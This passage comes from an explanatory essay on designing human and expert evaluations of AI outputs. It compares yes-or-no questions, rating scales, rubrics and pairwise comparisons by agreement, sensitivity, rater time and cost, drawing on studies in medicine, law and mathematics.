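| ABC-Eval | 3.3 | 15.2 |
| Turn ratings | 3.3 | 19.9 |
| Dialogue ratings | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Comparisons | 0.8 | 4.4 |

On average, yes-or-no questions about each turn were no more sensitive than 1-to-5 ratings. Both were more sensitive than judgements of whole conversations, so much of the gain probably comes from judging small pieces of text. Sensitivity varied widely between questions. The question about false facts separated all six pairs of chatbots, while the one about insulting or hateful replies separated none, because the chatbots almost never produced such replies.

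The time of 15.2 minutes covers only the smaller set of behaviours that Finch and colleagues kept after seeing the results. All 16 took 25.6 minutes, longer than the turn ratings. Choosing the best questions and reporting their performance on the same data also tends to flatter them. (The 4.4 minutes for comparisons seems to be the time for a pair, judging by the researchers' cost estimates, which would make it about 2.2 minutes per conversation.)

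The test of sensitivity gave each method the same number of conversations, which favours slow methods. An annotator could rate about five whole conversations in the time it takes to label one with the final set of behaviours. Finch and colleagues accept that a single rating of the whole dialogue may be the most cost-effective and robust way to measure overall quality. They recommend adding yes-or-no questions to find specific strengths and weaknesses. For example, the behaviour labels showed that the chatbots violated common sense in about 15% to 20% of their turns, which a developer could not have learned from an average quality rating of 3.5.

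Early trials of the method also suggest that a long checklist may work better when split into small tasks. Annotators first worked through three tasks with four to nine questions each, and complained that they couldn't keep track of so many. When Finch and colleagues divided the questions into tasks of no more than four, alpha among graduate annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.50. These trials used only a few conversations, and not the same ones each time.

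### Experts as authors of the questions

In current evaluations, experts often write the questions and a language model answers them for each output. This lets a developer apply the experts' standards to thousands of outputs, but the people running the evaluation have to check whether the model answers as experts would.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known example. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, describes it as a set of 5,000 health conversations built with 262 physicians across 60 countries. According to Zheng and colleagues, the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the normalised total, so good features can compensate for bad ones, and no criterion is essential.

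To check the automated grader, 186 of the physicians marked 34 of the more widely shared criteria as met or not met, producing 60,896 judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so two who guessed at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore a little under 0.4, lower than for the therapists' specific questions in *TN-Eval*. Splitting a property into yes-or-no questions doesn't remove thresholds, because each question has its own.

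Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being consistently stricter or more lenient than others, since differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in answers. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context that someone could have supplied, compared with 13% when there was no such uncertainty and 13% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. An organiser can therefore prevent some disagreements by adding missing details to the request, such as whether the patient has liver disease. Most would remain, however, because this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

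In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote separate criteria for each of 823 medical encounters. They evaluated notes by Hyperscribe, an AI system that turns recorded consultations into chart updates. For each encounter, a clinician read three to five notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria that explained the choice. Every rubric had to include one criterion about completeness and one about not repeating what the chart already contained. These two criteria are close to helpfulness and conciseness.

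A language model then scored both notes on each criterion, from 0 to 1, in three separate runs. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest total was above the worst note's highest. This test is useful for any checklist because it shows whether the questions reproduce the judgement the expert made without them. Of the 5,797 rubrics clinicians created, 3,060 passed.

The study used 1,646 of these rubrics, two for each encounter, written by 20 clinicians. The median gap between the best and worst notes was 83 points out of 100, but the acceptance rule guaranteed some gap. A better test is how similarly two clinicians' rubrics ranked ten other notes on the same encounter. The median Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across the seven versions of Hyperscribe. If there are no ties, these values correspond to the two rubrics putting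 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

Clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric. Once written, a rubric can be used to score any number of later versions without more of their time. Hyperscribe's maker, Canvas Medical, employed several of the researchers and paid for the clinicians' work.

Zheng and colleagues went further with *ClinConsensus*, which has 2,500 cases and 30 yes-or-no criteria for each. The criteria have equal weight, and an answer must meet at least ten of them to earn any credit. If an answer meets s criteria, its score is

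max(0, s − 9) / 21

so nine criteria earn nothing, ten earn about 5% and 20 earn 52%. Zheng and colleagues introduced the minimum because average scores reward answers that collect scattered points but miss the substance of the case. Across 11 language models, answers met 60% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 39% of the criteria about the case's own clinical content. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious each error is.

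Two groups of physicians independently judged the models' answers to 250 of the cases, making 82,500 yes-or-no decisions per group. The first group was mostly trainees and the second mostly more senior doctors. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well the groups matched on "met" and on "not met", where 1 is a perfect match. The mean was 0.77, and scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model. Both groups judged slightly more than half of the criteria met, so guessing would give about 0.5, and the mean corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54. The physicians often disagreed about plausible answers that implied but didn't state something important, such as when to seek emergency care.

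Rubrics have spread beyond medicine to law, where lawyers used them to score outputs in JudgmentBench. *Ask, Don't Judge* (2026) extends the method to automated judges with BinEval, in which a language model writes and answers the yes-or-no questions. BinEval matched or outperformed strong existing methods on three standard tests.

### Quality that no list foresaw

Suppose a fifth answer, E, gives everything in B and adds that taking painkillers on many days a month can cause headaches. A physician might well prefer E, since this could be the patient's real problem. But both answers score 10 out of 10 on the checklist, because its author didn't think to ask about painkillers. Critics of checklists argue that adding up small items misses good work that experts can recognise but would not have described in advance.

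The data on Hyperscribe give this objection some support. Almost half of the rubrics failed to reproduce their authors' choice of best and worst note, even though the clinicians had just read both. Some of the failures may have come from early drafts or mistakes by the automated scorer. One reviewer also said it was hard to separate notes that did not differ meaningfully.

*ClinConsensus* raises a similar doubt. Physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians judged that these answers met only 34% of the criteria. Physicians judged that the language models' answers met 51% to 54%, though on a different sample of cases. The models may have given better answers, but the criteria may also reward statements that a good doctor considers too obvious to write down.

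Medical educators have debated for decades whether examiners in objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs) should tick off items on a checklist or give a *global rating*, a graded judgement of the whole performance. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. One plausible reason is that an experienced doctor needs fewer questions than a student to reach the diagnosis, and so earns fewer ticks.

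In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 trainee doctors, checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with global ratings of the same performances, while scores on a nine-item competency scale had a correlation of 0.85. The higher correlation may partly reflect a halo effect. A separate knowledge test avoids that problem. Its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the global ratings and 0.14 with the checklist scores, but that difference could easily be due to chance in a group of this size.

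Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. Homer and colleagues cite a systematic review of 45 studies that used both formats to assess health professionals in simulations. Examiners agreed about equally well with checklists (0.81) and global ratings (0.78), and scores in the two formats correlated at 0.76. Global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next (0.80 compared with 0.69). Homer and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which checklists captured levels of expertise as well as rating scales did. Trainee doctors in their first to fourth years took a total of 27 stations, and there was only one where global ratings rose with experience but checklist scores did not.

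The choice of items may explain some of the conflict. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier research on physical examinations, in which checklists limited to items that help distinguish one diagnosis from another gave more generalisable scores than checklists of everything a student might do. A long list rewards thoroughness, which is not the same as expertise. For the paracetamol request, a question about the warning is more useful than several about facts that nearly every answer includes.

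The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on a checklist alone, but it doesn't show that global ratings are better. An organiser can ask physicians for both, as Homer and colleagues' medical school does. Its examiners complete a checklist and grade the whole performance from fail to excellent. The school then fits a straight line that predicts checklist scores from the grades, and uses the predicted score for a "borderline" grade as the pass mark.

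An evaluator of AI outputs could set a pass mark for a checklist in the same way, then read the outputs whose scores fall far from the line. If a physician grades an answer as excellent but it scores only 5 out of 10, the physician may have noticed something the checklist doesn't cover, or missed something it does. A short written reason from the physician would usually show which of these happened, and could suggest a new question for the checklist.

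## How much work each format asks of raters

The total time that raters spend on an evaluation is

outputs × raters × (reading time + questions × time per answer)

Changing a question from a graded scale to yes or no shortens only the time a rater takes to answer it, not the work that comes first, such as reading the output and checking facts. Adding questions can easily cancel out the time saved. For example, ABC-Eval's yes-or-no questions about every turn took 15.2 minutes per conversation, while rating the whole conversation from 1 to 5 took 2.8 minutes.

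### Quick answers in surveys

*AI Evals* says that raters using graded scales lose time debating whether something is a 3 or a 4. Market researchers have timed answers in both formats and mostly found that yes-or-no answers are faster.

Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011), in *Quick, simple and reliable*, had 148 Australian students judge six fast-food chains on eleven attributes, such as "greasy" and "cheap". The students answered all 66 questions with yes or no, and a week later answered them again on a six-point scale. The yes-or-no version took an average of 4 minutes, or about 3.6 seconds per question, and the six-point version took 6 minutes, or about 5.5 seconds per question. Seventy percent of the students found the yes-or-no version easy, compared with 45% for the scale.

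Every student did the yes-or-no version first. Practice should have made the second version quicker, so the true difference in speed may be larger, unless boredom slowed the students down. Dolnicar and Grün (2005), in *Answer format effects revisited*, varied the order and still found the yes-or-no format quicker. Dolnicar and Leisch (2012), in *One legacy of Mazanec*, found the same when they compared it with a seven-point scale.

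The evidence on which formats people find easy or pleasant is less consistent. Dolnicar and colleagues note that respondents in Preston and Colman's study found a six-point scale easier than yes or no. In *The User-Friendliness of Alternative Answer Formats* (Dolnicar and Grün, 2006), 263 students chose the format for a questionnaire. Of these students, 35% chose a seven-point scale, 32% chose yes or no, and only 11% chose to mark a position on a line or give a percentage.

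The students had almost nothing to read. Someone who knows McDonald's can decide at once whether it is greasy, but a physician has to read a model's answer before judging it. The table applies the students' times per question to outputs that take longer to read.

| Reading time per output | Time saved by yes or no, one question | Time saved, ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| 10 seconds | 12% | 28% |
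| 1 minute | 3% | 16% |
| 200 seconds | 1% | 7% |
| 1 hour | 0.05% | 0.5% |

*GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on tasks from real occupations. Experts took over an hour on average for each comparison of finished pieces of work.

A yes-or-no judgement carries less information than a graded rating, so it has to take less time to be as efficient. In the earlier example with pass rates of 70% and 79.5%, it would have to cut the time per output by about 42%. The students saved less than that, even if reading time is left out. With the threshold in the ideal place, a 31% cut would be enough, but the saving would be that large only for outputs that take almost no time to read.

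Experts may spend much longer than 5.5 seconds choosing a mark. If a physician read an answer for a minute, then took 30 seconds to choose between a 3 and a 4 but only 10 seconds to choose between yes and no, the yes-or-no format would cut the total time by 22%. But a physician who finds an answer borderline can also spend a long time choosing between yes and no.

### A study in which yes or no was slower

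In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) timed people as they judged AI outputs. The researchers work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany. The institute's repository lists the paper as a preprint, with the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics as its conference.

Popp and colleagues compared four ways of judging outputs, plus spoken and written feedback. Twenty people took part, five for each way of judging. All evaluated the same eight short texts, in which four language models explained why a research organisation conducts listening tests. The researchers had picked a good and a bad text from each model. The ten criteria included correctness, readability and non-redundancy (no unnecessary repetition).

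The table gives the mean time per participant, the number of participants the researchers estimated a full study would need, and what that study would cost at €12 an hour.

| Format | Task | Minutes | To compare the eight texts | To compare the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 80 ratings | 26.4 | 13 people, €69 | 32 people, €169 |
| Yes or no, with "I don't know" | 80 answers | 32.6 | 160 people, €1,044 | 382 people, €2,492 |
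| Best and worst of four texts | 28 sets of four | 38.2 | 153 people, €1,170 | 285 people, €2,179 |
| All pairs | 280 choices | 61.4 | 187 people, €2,297 | 299 people, €3,673 |

Yes-or-no judgements took 23% longer than ratings on the five-point scale, and the comparison formats took longer still. Choosing between two texts took about 13 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for a five-point rating, but raters had to judge 28 pairs on ten criteria each. The best-worst format covered only two criteria, honesty and comprehensibility, but it took 19 minutes per criterion, compared with less than 3 minutes for the five-point scale.

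Participants disliked something about every format:

- **Five-point scale:** all five complained about scrolling up and down the long pages, although most approved of the scale itself.
- **Yes or no:** two of the five wanted more options, such as "partly true".
- **Best and worst of four:** participants complained less about repetition than those who compared pairs, but they found it hard to pick a best and a worst.
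- **All pairs:** three of the five found the task tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim the texts.

Some problems had little to do with the format. Across all groups, 45% of participants had difficulty deciding whether a text was honest, and some couldn't tell readability from fluency. Several had to ask the supervisor for clarification before they could finish.

### Why twenty people can't settle the question

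With five people per format, one slow reader can change an average by several minutes. Times in the five-point group had a standard deviation of about 5 minutes. If times in the yes-or-no group varied as much, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average time would range from the yes-or-no group being about 1 minute faster to more than 13 minutes slower.

Rating time can change a lot even when the format stays the same. In a companion study, *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues redesigned the pages for the five-point scale and gave the same texts to five new people. The new pages were half as long and kept the text in view, but participants took about 16 minutes longer, more than twice the difference between the five-point scale and yes-or-no judgements in the first study.

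Participants spent much of the extra time writing comments. The new pages included a clearer request to explain decisions, and the average participant wrote 177 words, up from 52. Some also spent longer reading the instructions and definitions. The extra effort may have improved the ratings, since participants chose the middle mark 33 times, down from 59. But the researchers had also changed the labels on the scale, which could have had the same effect.

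The yes-or-no result is more puzzling given the page layout, which should have favoured that format. In the first study, the yes-or-no group saw all the questions in one compact table, while the five-point group had to scroll. The yes-or-no participants may have struggled to fit partly true texts into two categories, or they may have been slower workers in general.

The estimated sample sizes are even less dependable than the times. Popp and colleagues estimate that comparing the eight texts takes 12 times as many participants with yes or no as with the five-point scale, but a power calculation based on the answers of five people per format is little more than a guess. In the calculations for two systems, yes or no needed between 1.4 and 3.2 times as many outputs as five ideally placed points. Yes or no was unusually uninformative in Popp and colleagues' study because the texts differed so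 much that all five participants sometimes said yes to every good text.

The participants also had an easier job than expert raters. They had to pass an English test, but they didn't need professional knowledge to recognize nonsense, and one of the eight texts consisted of punctuation and the letters A to E. They checked the texts against a short paragraph on the same page. A physician checking a drug dose may have to look it up, which adds the same amount of time in every format.

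### Whole answers and single sentences

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) timed physicians as they judged medical answers. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each with one answer by physicians, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1 405B. They hired six physicians through a freelance platform for $25 an hour and assigned three to each of the 300 answers. The physicians judged whether each answer was correct and relevant to the question, and whether it communicated risks.

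The physicians rated either the whole answer or up to six of its sentences separately, each judged in the context of the full answer. Both versions used the same five-point scale, from "disagree" to "agree". The study therefore compares large and small units of text and doesn't test yes-or-no judgements against a graded scale.

Whole answers took 239 seconds on average, and sentence-by-sentence rating took 460. Those times allow a rough estimate of how much was reading:

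1. A whole answer needed 3 ratings and six sentences needed 18, so the second method added 15 ratings.
2. The extra ratings took 460 − 239 = 221 seconds, or about 15 seconds each.
3. Three ratings at 15 seconds each account for about 44 seconds of the time for a whole answer.
4. The other 195 seconds, or 82%, went on reading and checking.

This assumes that rating a sentence takes as long as rating a whole answer and that every answer had six sentences to rate. If answers averaged five sentences, reading would still take 184 seconds. If yes-or-no judgements cut the time for each rating by a third, as in the fast-food survey, they would save about 15 seconds per answer, or 6%.

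### How demanding the work felt

Bologna and colleagues also measured workload with questions from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. It covers six aspects of workload. People usually rate each on a 20-point scale from very low to very high (*Small Cues, Big Differences*, 2025). The physicians used a seven-point scale and answered once for each method, at the end of the study.

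| Aspect | Whole answers | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Physical demand | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Time pressure | 3.83 | 3.50 |
| Performance (how successful they felt) | 6.00 | 6.33 |
| Effort | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| Frustration | 2.50 | 1.50 |

The physicians worked harder when rating sentences but felt less frustrated and slightly more successful. One preferred rating sentences, despite the extra mental effort, because it allowed a deeper judgement. Another found it tricky because each sentence depended on the rest of the answer. With six physicians, a three-point change in one person's score could shift the average by 0.5, so only the broad pattern deserves much attention.

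An organiser who wants a single workload score has to check the direction of the performance scale. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) reproduces the original wording, which runs from "perfect" to "failure", so a high mark is bad. In the table above, a high mark is good, so the organiser would have to reverse the performance score before adding it to the others.

### What the extra time bought

Sentence-by-sentence rating raised agreement on some properties and lowered it on others. The figures below are Randolph's kappa, calculated after Bologna and colleagues merged the five-point scale into three points.

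| Property | Whole answers | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The researchers suggest that a physician can check a factual claim on its own, whereas relevance depends on several sentences taken together. A missing warning is hard to judge in either format because no sentence contains it. When they reduced each answer's sentence ratings to a single yes or no, agreement about risks fell to 0.27, so the apparent gain for risks isn't reliable.

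The 0.90 for correctness is also less impressive than it looks, because physicians judged nearly every sentence correct and Randolph's kappa does not adjust for that.

Length had a striking effect on the correctness scores, which run from 0 to 1. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Writer of the answer | Average length in tokens | Score for whole answers | Score for sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
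| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Physicians gave the longest answers the highest scores when judging whole answers, but the lowest when judging individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality. If so, raters judging whole answers could favour a padded response like answer A over a concise one like B, even when asked only about correctness.

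Omissions could also explain the pattern. Short answers leave more out, and a physician who notices a gap might lower the mark for correctness. Answer C would pass a sentence-by-sentence check because everything it says about paracetamol is true, but the patient could still take an overdose. An organiser who uses sentence ratings should therefore ask at least one question about the whole answer, such as whether it leaves out anything the patient needs.

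### Rating three sentences instead of six

Bologna and colleagues propose rating only three sentences per answer, which they estimate would cut the cost by about half, to roughly that of rating whole answers. Scores from three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with scores from all six.

Both claims need qualification. The three sentences are among the six, so the two scores would correlate at about 0.7 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated. Halving the number of sentences would halve the time only if reading the answer took no time. The researchers selected subsets of ratings they had already collected, so these results don't show how long physicians would take on the shorter task. If physicians still read the whole answer, which takes an estimated 195 seconds, the total would be about 328 seconds, a saving of 29%.

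Sampling also misses errors. If one of six sentences gives a dangerous dose, a random sample of three will miss it half the time. An evaluator can accept such misses when comparing the average quality of two systems, but not when deciding whether a particular answer is safe to send to a patient.

### A budget for 100 answers

Suppose three physicians are to judge 100 answers for correctness, relevance and risks. The first and last rows of the table use the times Bologna and colleagues measured, and the other two use the estimates above.

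| Method | Seconds per answer | Total hours | Cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers, five points | 239 | 19.9 | $499 |
| Whole answers, yes or no (estimate) | 225 | 18.7 | $468 |
| Three sentences, five points (estimate) | 328 | 27.3 | $682 |
| Six sentences, five points | 460 | 38.3 | $958 |

Switching to yes-or-no judgements saves a little over an hour, while rating whole answers instead of six sentences saves more than 18 hours. *JudgmentBench* (2026) values its partner firms' time at $1,000 an hour, which would make the larger saving worth over $18,000.

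Teams need to budget separate time for written reasons. If a physician spends a minute explaining each judgement, 300 judgements take five extra hours, several times what yes-or-no judgements save. The reasons may well be worth the time, but a team that adopts pass or fail with a written critique is unlikely to finish faster.

The order of the questions also affects the workload. If physicians rate all the answers on one property before starting the next, to avoid halo effects, they have to reread every answer for each additional property. With 195 seconds of reading and 15 seconds per rating, two properties take 225 seconds per answer in one pass and 420 in two. The second reading would probably be quicker, so 420 is an upper estimate.

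An organiser can also use the same 300 readings differently. Three physicians could all rate the same 25 answers, which takes 75 readings and gives some measure of agreement, and then divide another 225 answers between them. The evaluation would then cover 250 answers instead of 100. This makes a comparison of two systems more precise, provided that each physician rates equal numbers of outputs from each system. It is a poor choice if the verdict on each answer matters, because only one physician would rate most of the answers.

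### Fatigue

People who find a questionnaire long and tedious may stop answering properly towards the end, which is one reason Dolnicar and colleagues favour shorter formats. Similarly, some participants in the Fraunhofer study skimmed texts while comparing pairs. Skimming is particularly harmful in expert evaluation because a tired physician who can still notice clumsy writing may miss a wrong dose.

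In the budget above, each physician would spend 6.6 hours rating whole answers or 12.8 hours rating individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues divided the work into batches of nine answers. At the average times, a batch takes 36 minutes to rate by whole answer and 69 minutes to rate by sentence. Sessions of similar length would therefore need about half as many answers in a sentence-by-sentence batch.

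They also shuffled the questions within each batch and kept the three answers to each question together, so that physicians wouldn't have to keep returning to the same patient's problem. Random order keeps fatigue from mainly affecting the ratings of one system's outputs, though it doesn't make raters less tired.

An organiser can check whether tiredness is affecting the judgements by repeating some early outputs at the end. Bologna and colleagues did this with six answers per physician. When rating whole answers, physicians gave the same judgement the second time in 97% of cases for correctness, 86% for relevance and 47% for risks. Six answers are too few for firm conclusions, and a changed mark might reflect a new standard instead of fatigue. Repeating a few outputs within the first session as well would give a baseline for how often physicians change their minds when fresh.

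## Choosing the better of two outputs

A strict physician and a generous one may give different marks to the same two complete answers, one padded and one short, but both would choose the short one. Comparisons therefore largely avoid the problem of experts setting different thresholds.

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published a theory of such choices in 1927. According to *JudgmentBench*, he had observed that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one on its own.

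Two answers to the same request also share a context, so a physician can compare their conciseness without adjusting the standard for each request. A physician who marks conciseness from 1 to 5 has to make that adjustment, because three sentences are enough for a question about paracetamol but far too few for one about chemotherapy.

Comparing two outputs isn't always easier, particularly when each is better in a different way. In AttuneBench, for example, annotators agreed less about which of two responses was better than about the answers to yes-or-no questions.

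### From choices to scores

Thurstone assumed that each output has a certain quality, and that people perceive the difference between two outputs with some random error. They choose whichever output seems better at that moment. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, works in nearly the same way but uses a more convenient curve:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_B − θ_A))

θ_A and θ_B are the scores of the two outputs. If B wins a share p of the comparisons, the gap θ_B − θ_A is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* chose the output that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time, which gives a gap of ln(0.669 / 0.331), or about 0.70. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 2 means the better output wins 88% of the time.

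The model can combine results from different pairs. If B beats A 66.9% of the time and A beats C just as often, B's score should be about 1.41 higher than C's, and B should win 80% of their comparisons. If physicians split evenly between B and C, a single score per output can't describe their preferences.

### What a preference leaves out

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the model's predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Researchers therefore choose the zero point arbitrarily, for example by making the scores sum to zero, and no point on the scale means "acceptable". If a physician prefers answer B to answer A, both might be safe to give to a patient, or only B, or neither.

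The scores can also misrepresent the size of a difference. If physicians compared B with a copy of B that contained one spelling mistake, nearly all of them would choose the original, so the model would estimate a large gap. If they compared B with A, a few might choose A for its extra explanation, and the estimated gap would be smaller, even though six paragraphs of padding matter more than a spelling mistake. If B won every comparison, the estimated gap would be infinite.

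### Ties and the order of presentation

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could not declare a tie. They were instructed to follow even a slight preference, because this would get the most information from each vote. Other researchers allow ties and count a tie as half a win for each output.

Suppose physicians make 100 comparisons, choose B 50 times and A 20 times, and find 30 pairs too close to call. If each tie counts as half a win, B scores 65%. If the physicians had to choose in those 30 cases and did so at random, B would still score 65% on average, but luck would typically move the result by about 3 points. If they had slight preferences in those cases, forcing a choice would reveal them. However, when ties aren't allowed, an even split could mean either that physicians disagree strongly or that nobody sees much difference.

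Raters may also favour whichever output they see first. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, allow for this in automated judges by adding a term γ to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_first − θ_second + γ))

If γ is 0.2, the first of two equally good outputs wins 55% of the time. An organiser can also use γ for human raters. Randomising the order of the outputs is simpler and stops the order from consistently favouring one system.

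### How quickly the pairs multiply

With n outputs there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so three outputs give 3 pairs, eight give 28 and twenty give 190. Comparing all 28 pairs was the slowest format in the Fraunhofer study. This growth matters less when an evaluator compares only two systems, because 100 requests then produce 100 pairs.

Raters don't have to compare every pair. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, analysed how the choice of pairs affects the error in the scores. If each of 20 outputs is compared with only four others, raters judge 40 pairs instead of 190. For the same total number of judgements, the error in the scores shrinks at a similar rate as with all 190, provided the pairs are well spread.

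A bad design splits the outputs into two groups, compares them thoroughly within each group, and compares only one pair across the groups. The evaluator's estimate of the gap between the groups then depends entirely on that pair. Without it, the evaluator could not place the two groups on the same scale.

### A test with 51 lawyers

*JudgmentBench* offers the most direct evidence on comparisons by experts. It covers 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or finding the clauses in a contract that a change of ownership would trigger. The 51 practising lawyers who took part had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at large American law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the others.

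The researchers needed outputs whose quality was known without using either method under test. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 outputs for each task at each of three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The level applied to six qualities at once, including precision, completeness and nuance. Another language model compared outputs from neighbouring levels and preferred the higher-level one in 67 to 69 of 100 pairs. Some other ways of varying quality produced clearer differences, but the researchers didn't want the comparisons to be trivially easy.

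For each task, a lawyer received one output from each of the three levels and either scored them all with a rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from one task to the next. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate (share of pairs in the intended order) | 0.669 | 0.542 |
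| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation makes comparisons look almost perfect because it pools many lawyers' judgements. Each pair of levels received an average of 17 judgements per task. If each lawyer independently makes the intended choice 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 lawyers will do so about 93% of the time. The win rate describes individual judgements better, and by that measure the advantage is more modest. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed in only 55.3% of cases, although they had usually read different outputs.

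Pooling lawyers' rubric scores helped little, probably because the criteria rarely distinguished between levels, a problem that adding lawyers can't fix. On a single criterion, outputs from two levels earned the same points about three-quarters of the time.

Each of these rubrics was written for one task and listed 2 to 26 criteria with points attached. The study didn't test formats with just one yes-or-no question or one mark from 1 to 5, so it can't show that comparisons beat those formats. Giving one mark would probably also take much less time than filling in a long rubric.

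The time saved also depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs require either three comparisons or three rubric scores. With six outputs, comparing all 15 pairs would take about 29 minutes at the median speed, while scoring each output with the rubric would take about 28 minutes in total.

### Reversing the lengths

The better outputs in *JudgmentBench* were nearly always longer, and excellent ones were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer output would have made the intended choice in 99.3% of comparisons.

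The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent output and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. For example, if the excellent output was 1,500 words long and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had to be about 2,000.

The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs. After the reversal, they preferred it in only 43.7%. To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output as much as being shorter now hurt it:

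- Before: 70.3 = 50 + Q + L
- After: 43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Length accounts for an estimated 13.3 points, or about 66%, of the original 20.3-point advantage, and everything else accounts for the other 7.0 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share not due to length.

This experiment makes it hard to treat the original win rate as a measure of how well lawyers recognise quality independently of length. The lawyers weren't necessarily biased towards length, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the model may have improved the weaker output while extending it. The researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so length may have affected those scores too.

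Experience may also matter. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the intended output about 56% of the time, compared with 75% for those with three years or less. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or their idea of good legal work may differ from the one in the model's instructions. However, the senior group had only seven people and the junior group only three.

### Comparing mathematical proofs

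In a study first released in May 2026, Petrov and colleagues evaluated mathematical proofs by language models on properties such as conciseness and how much calculation they required. They first had people rate each property from 0 to 5, but they struggled to write a suitable rubric and the ratings were too noisy to support conclusions, so they switched to comparing two proofs of the same problem. They give no agreement figures for the 0-to-5 ratings, so it's unclear how much the switch helped.

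Three of the researchers and an outside annotator with experience of mathematical olympiads compared proofs on five properties. Identical answers counted as full agreement, and if one annotator chose a proof while another called a tie, that counted as half. Average agreement was between 81% and 85% for four of the properties but only 58% for conciseness. Random answers would score at least 50%. The annotators noticed that proofs were wordy in different ways, and that their choices depended on which redundant parts they focused on.

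A comparison therefore still requires a definition of the property. Petrov and colleagues replaced human judgements of conciseness with a measurement. A language model shortens each proof as much as it can without changing the argument, and the researchers divide the original word count by the new one. A lower ratio means a more concise proof. This measure matched the human choices 60% of the time, compared with 42% for preferring the shorter proof.

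The researchers also tried both formats with automated judges. For two of the properties, scores from 0 to 10 matched human preferences about 66% of the time, while direct comparisons matched them 82% and 85% of the time. This test favours comparisons somewhat, because the human judgements were comparisons too.

Petrov and colleagues compared two proofs only if both were correct. When they dropped this requirement, 26 of the 32 ratings for the eight less accurate models rose, because incorrect proofs could look simple and elegant. Physicians who compared medical answers on conciseness alone could make the same mistake by choosing C, which is short because it omits a vital warning.

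### Comparing outputs with professional work

Comparing an output with work of a known standard gives evaluators a better idea of how good it is in absolute terms. *GDPval*, from OpenAI, does this with tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. For the 220 tasks in its public set, experts in the relevant occupation rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional, and explain their choices. Each model did each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model.

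In the original 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Comparison with a professional is more informative than comparison with another model, because the reader knows roughly what standard the output met. An output can still lose to an outstanding professional's work and be good enough to use, or beat a careless professional's work and be unacceptable. The score also depends on how ties are counted. A model that tied every comparison would score 100% for "won or tied" but only 50% if ties counted as half a win.

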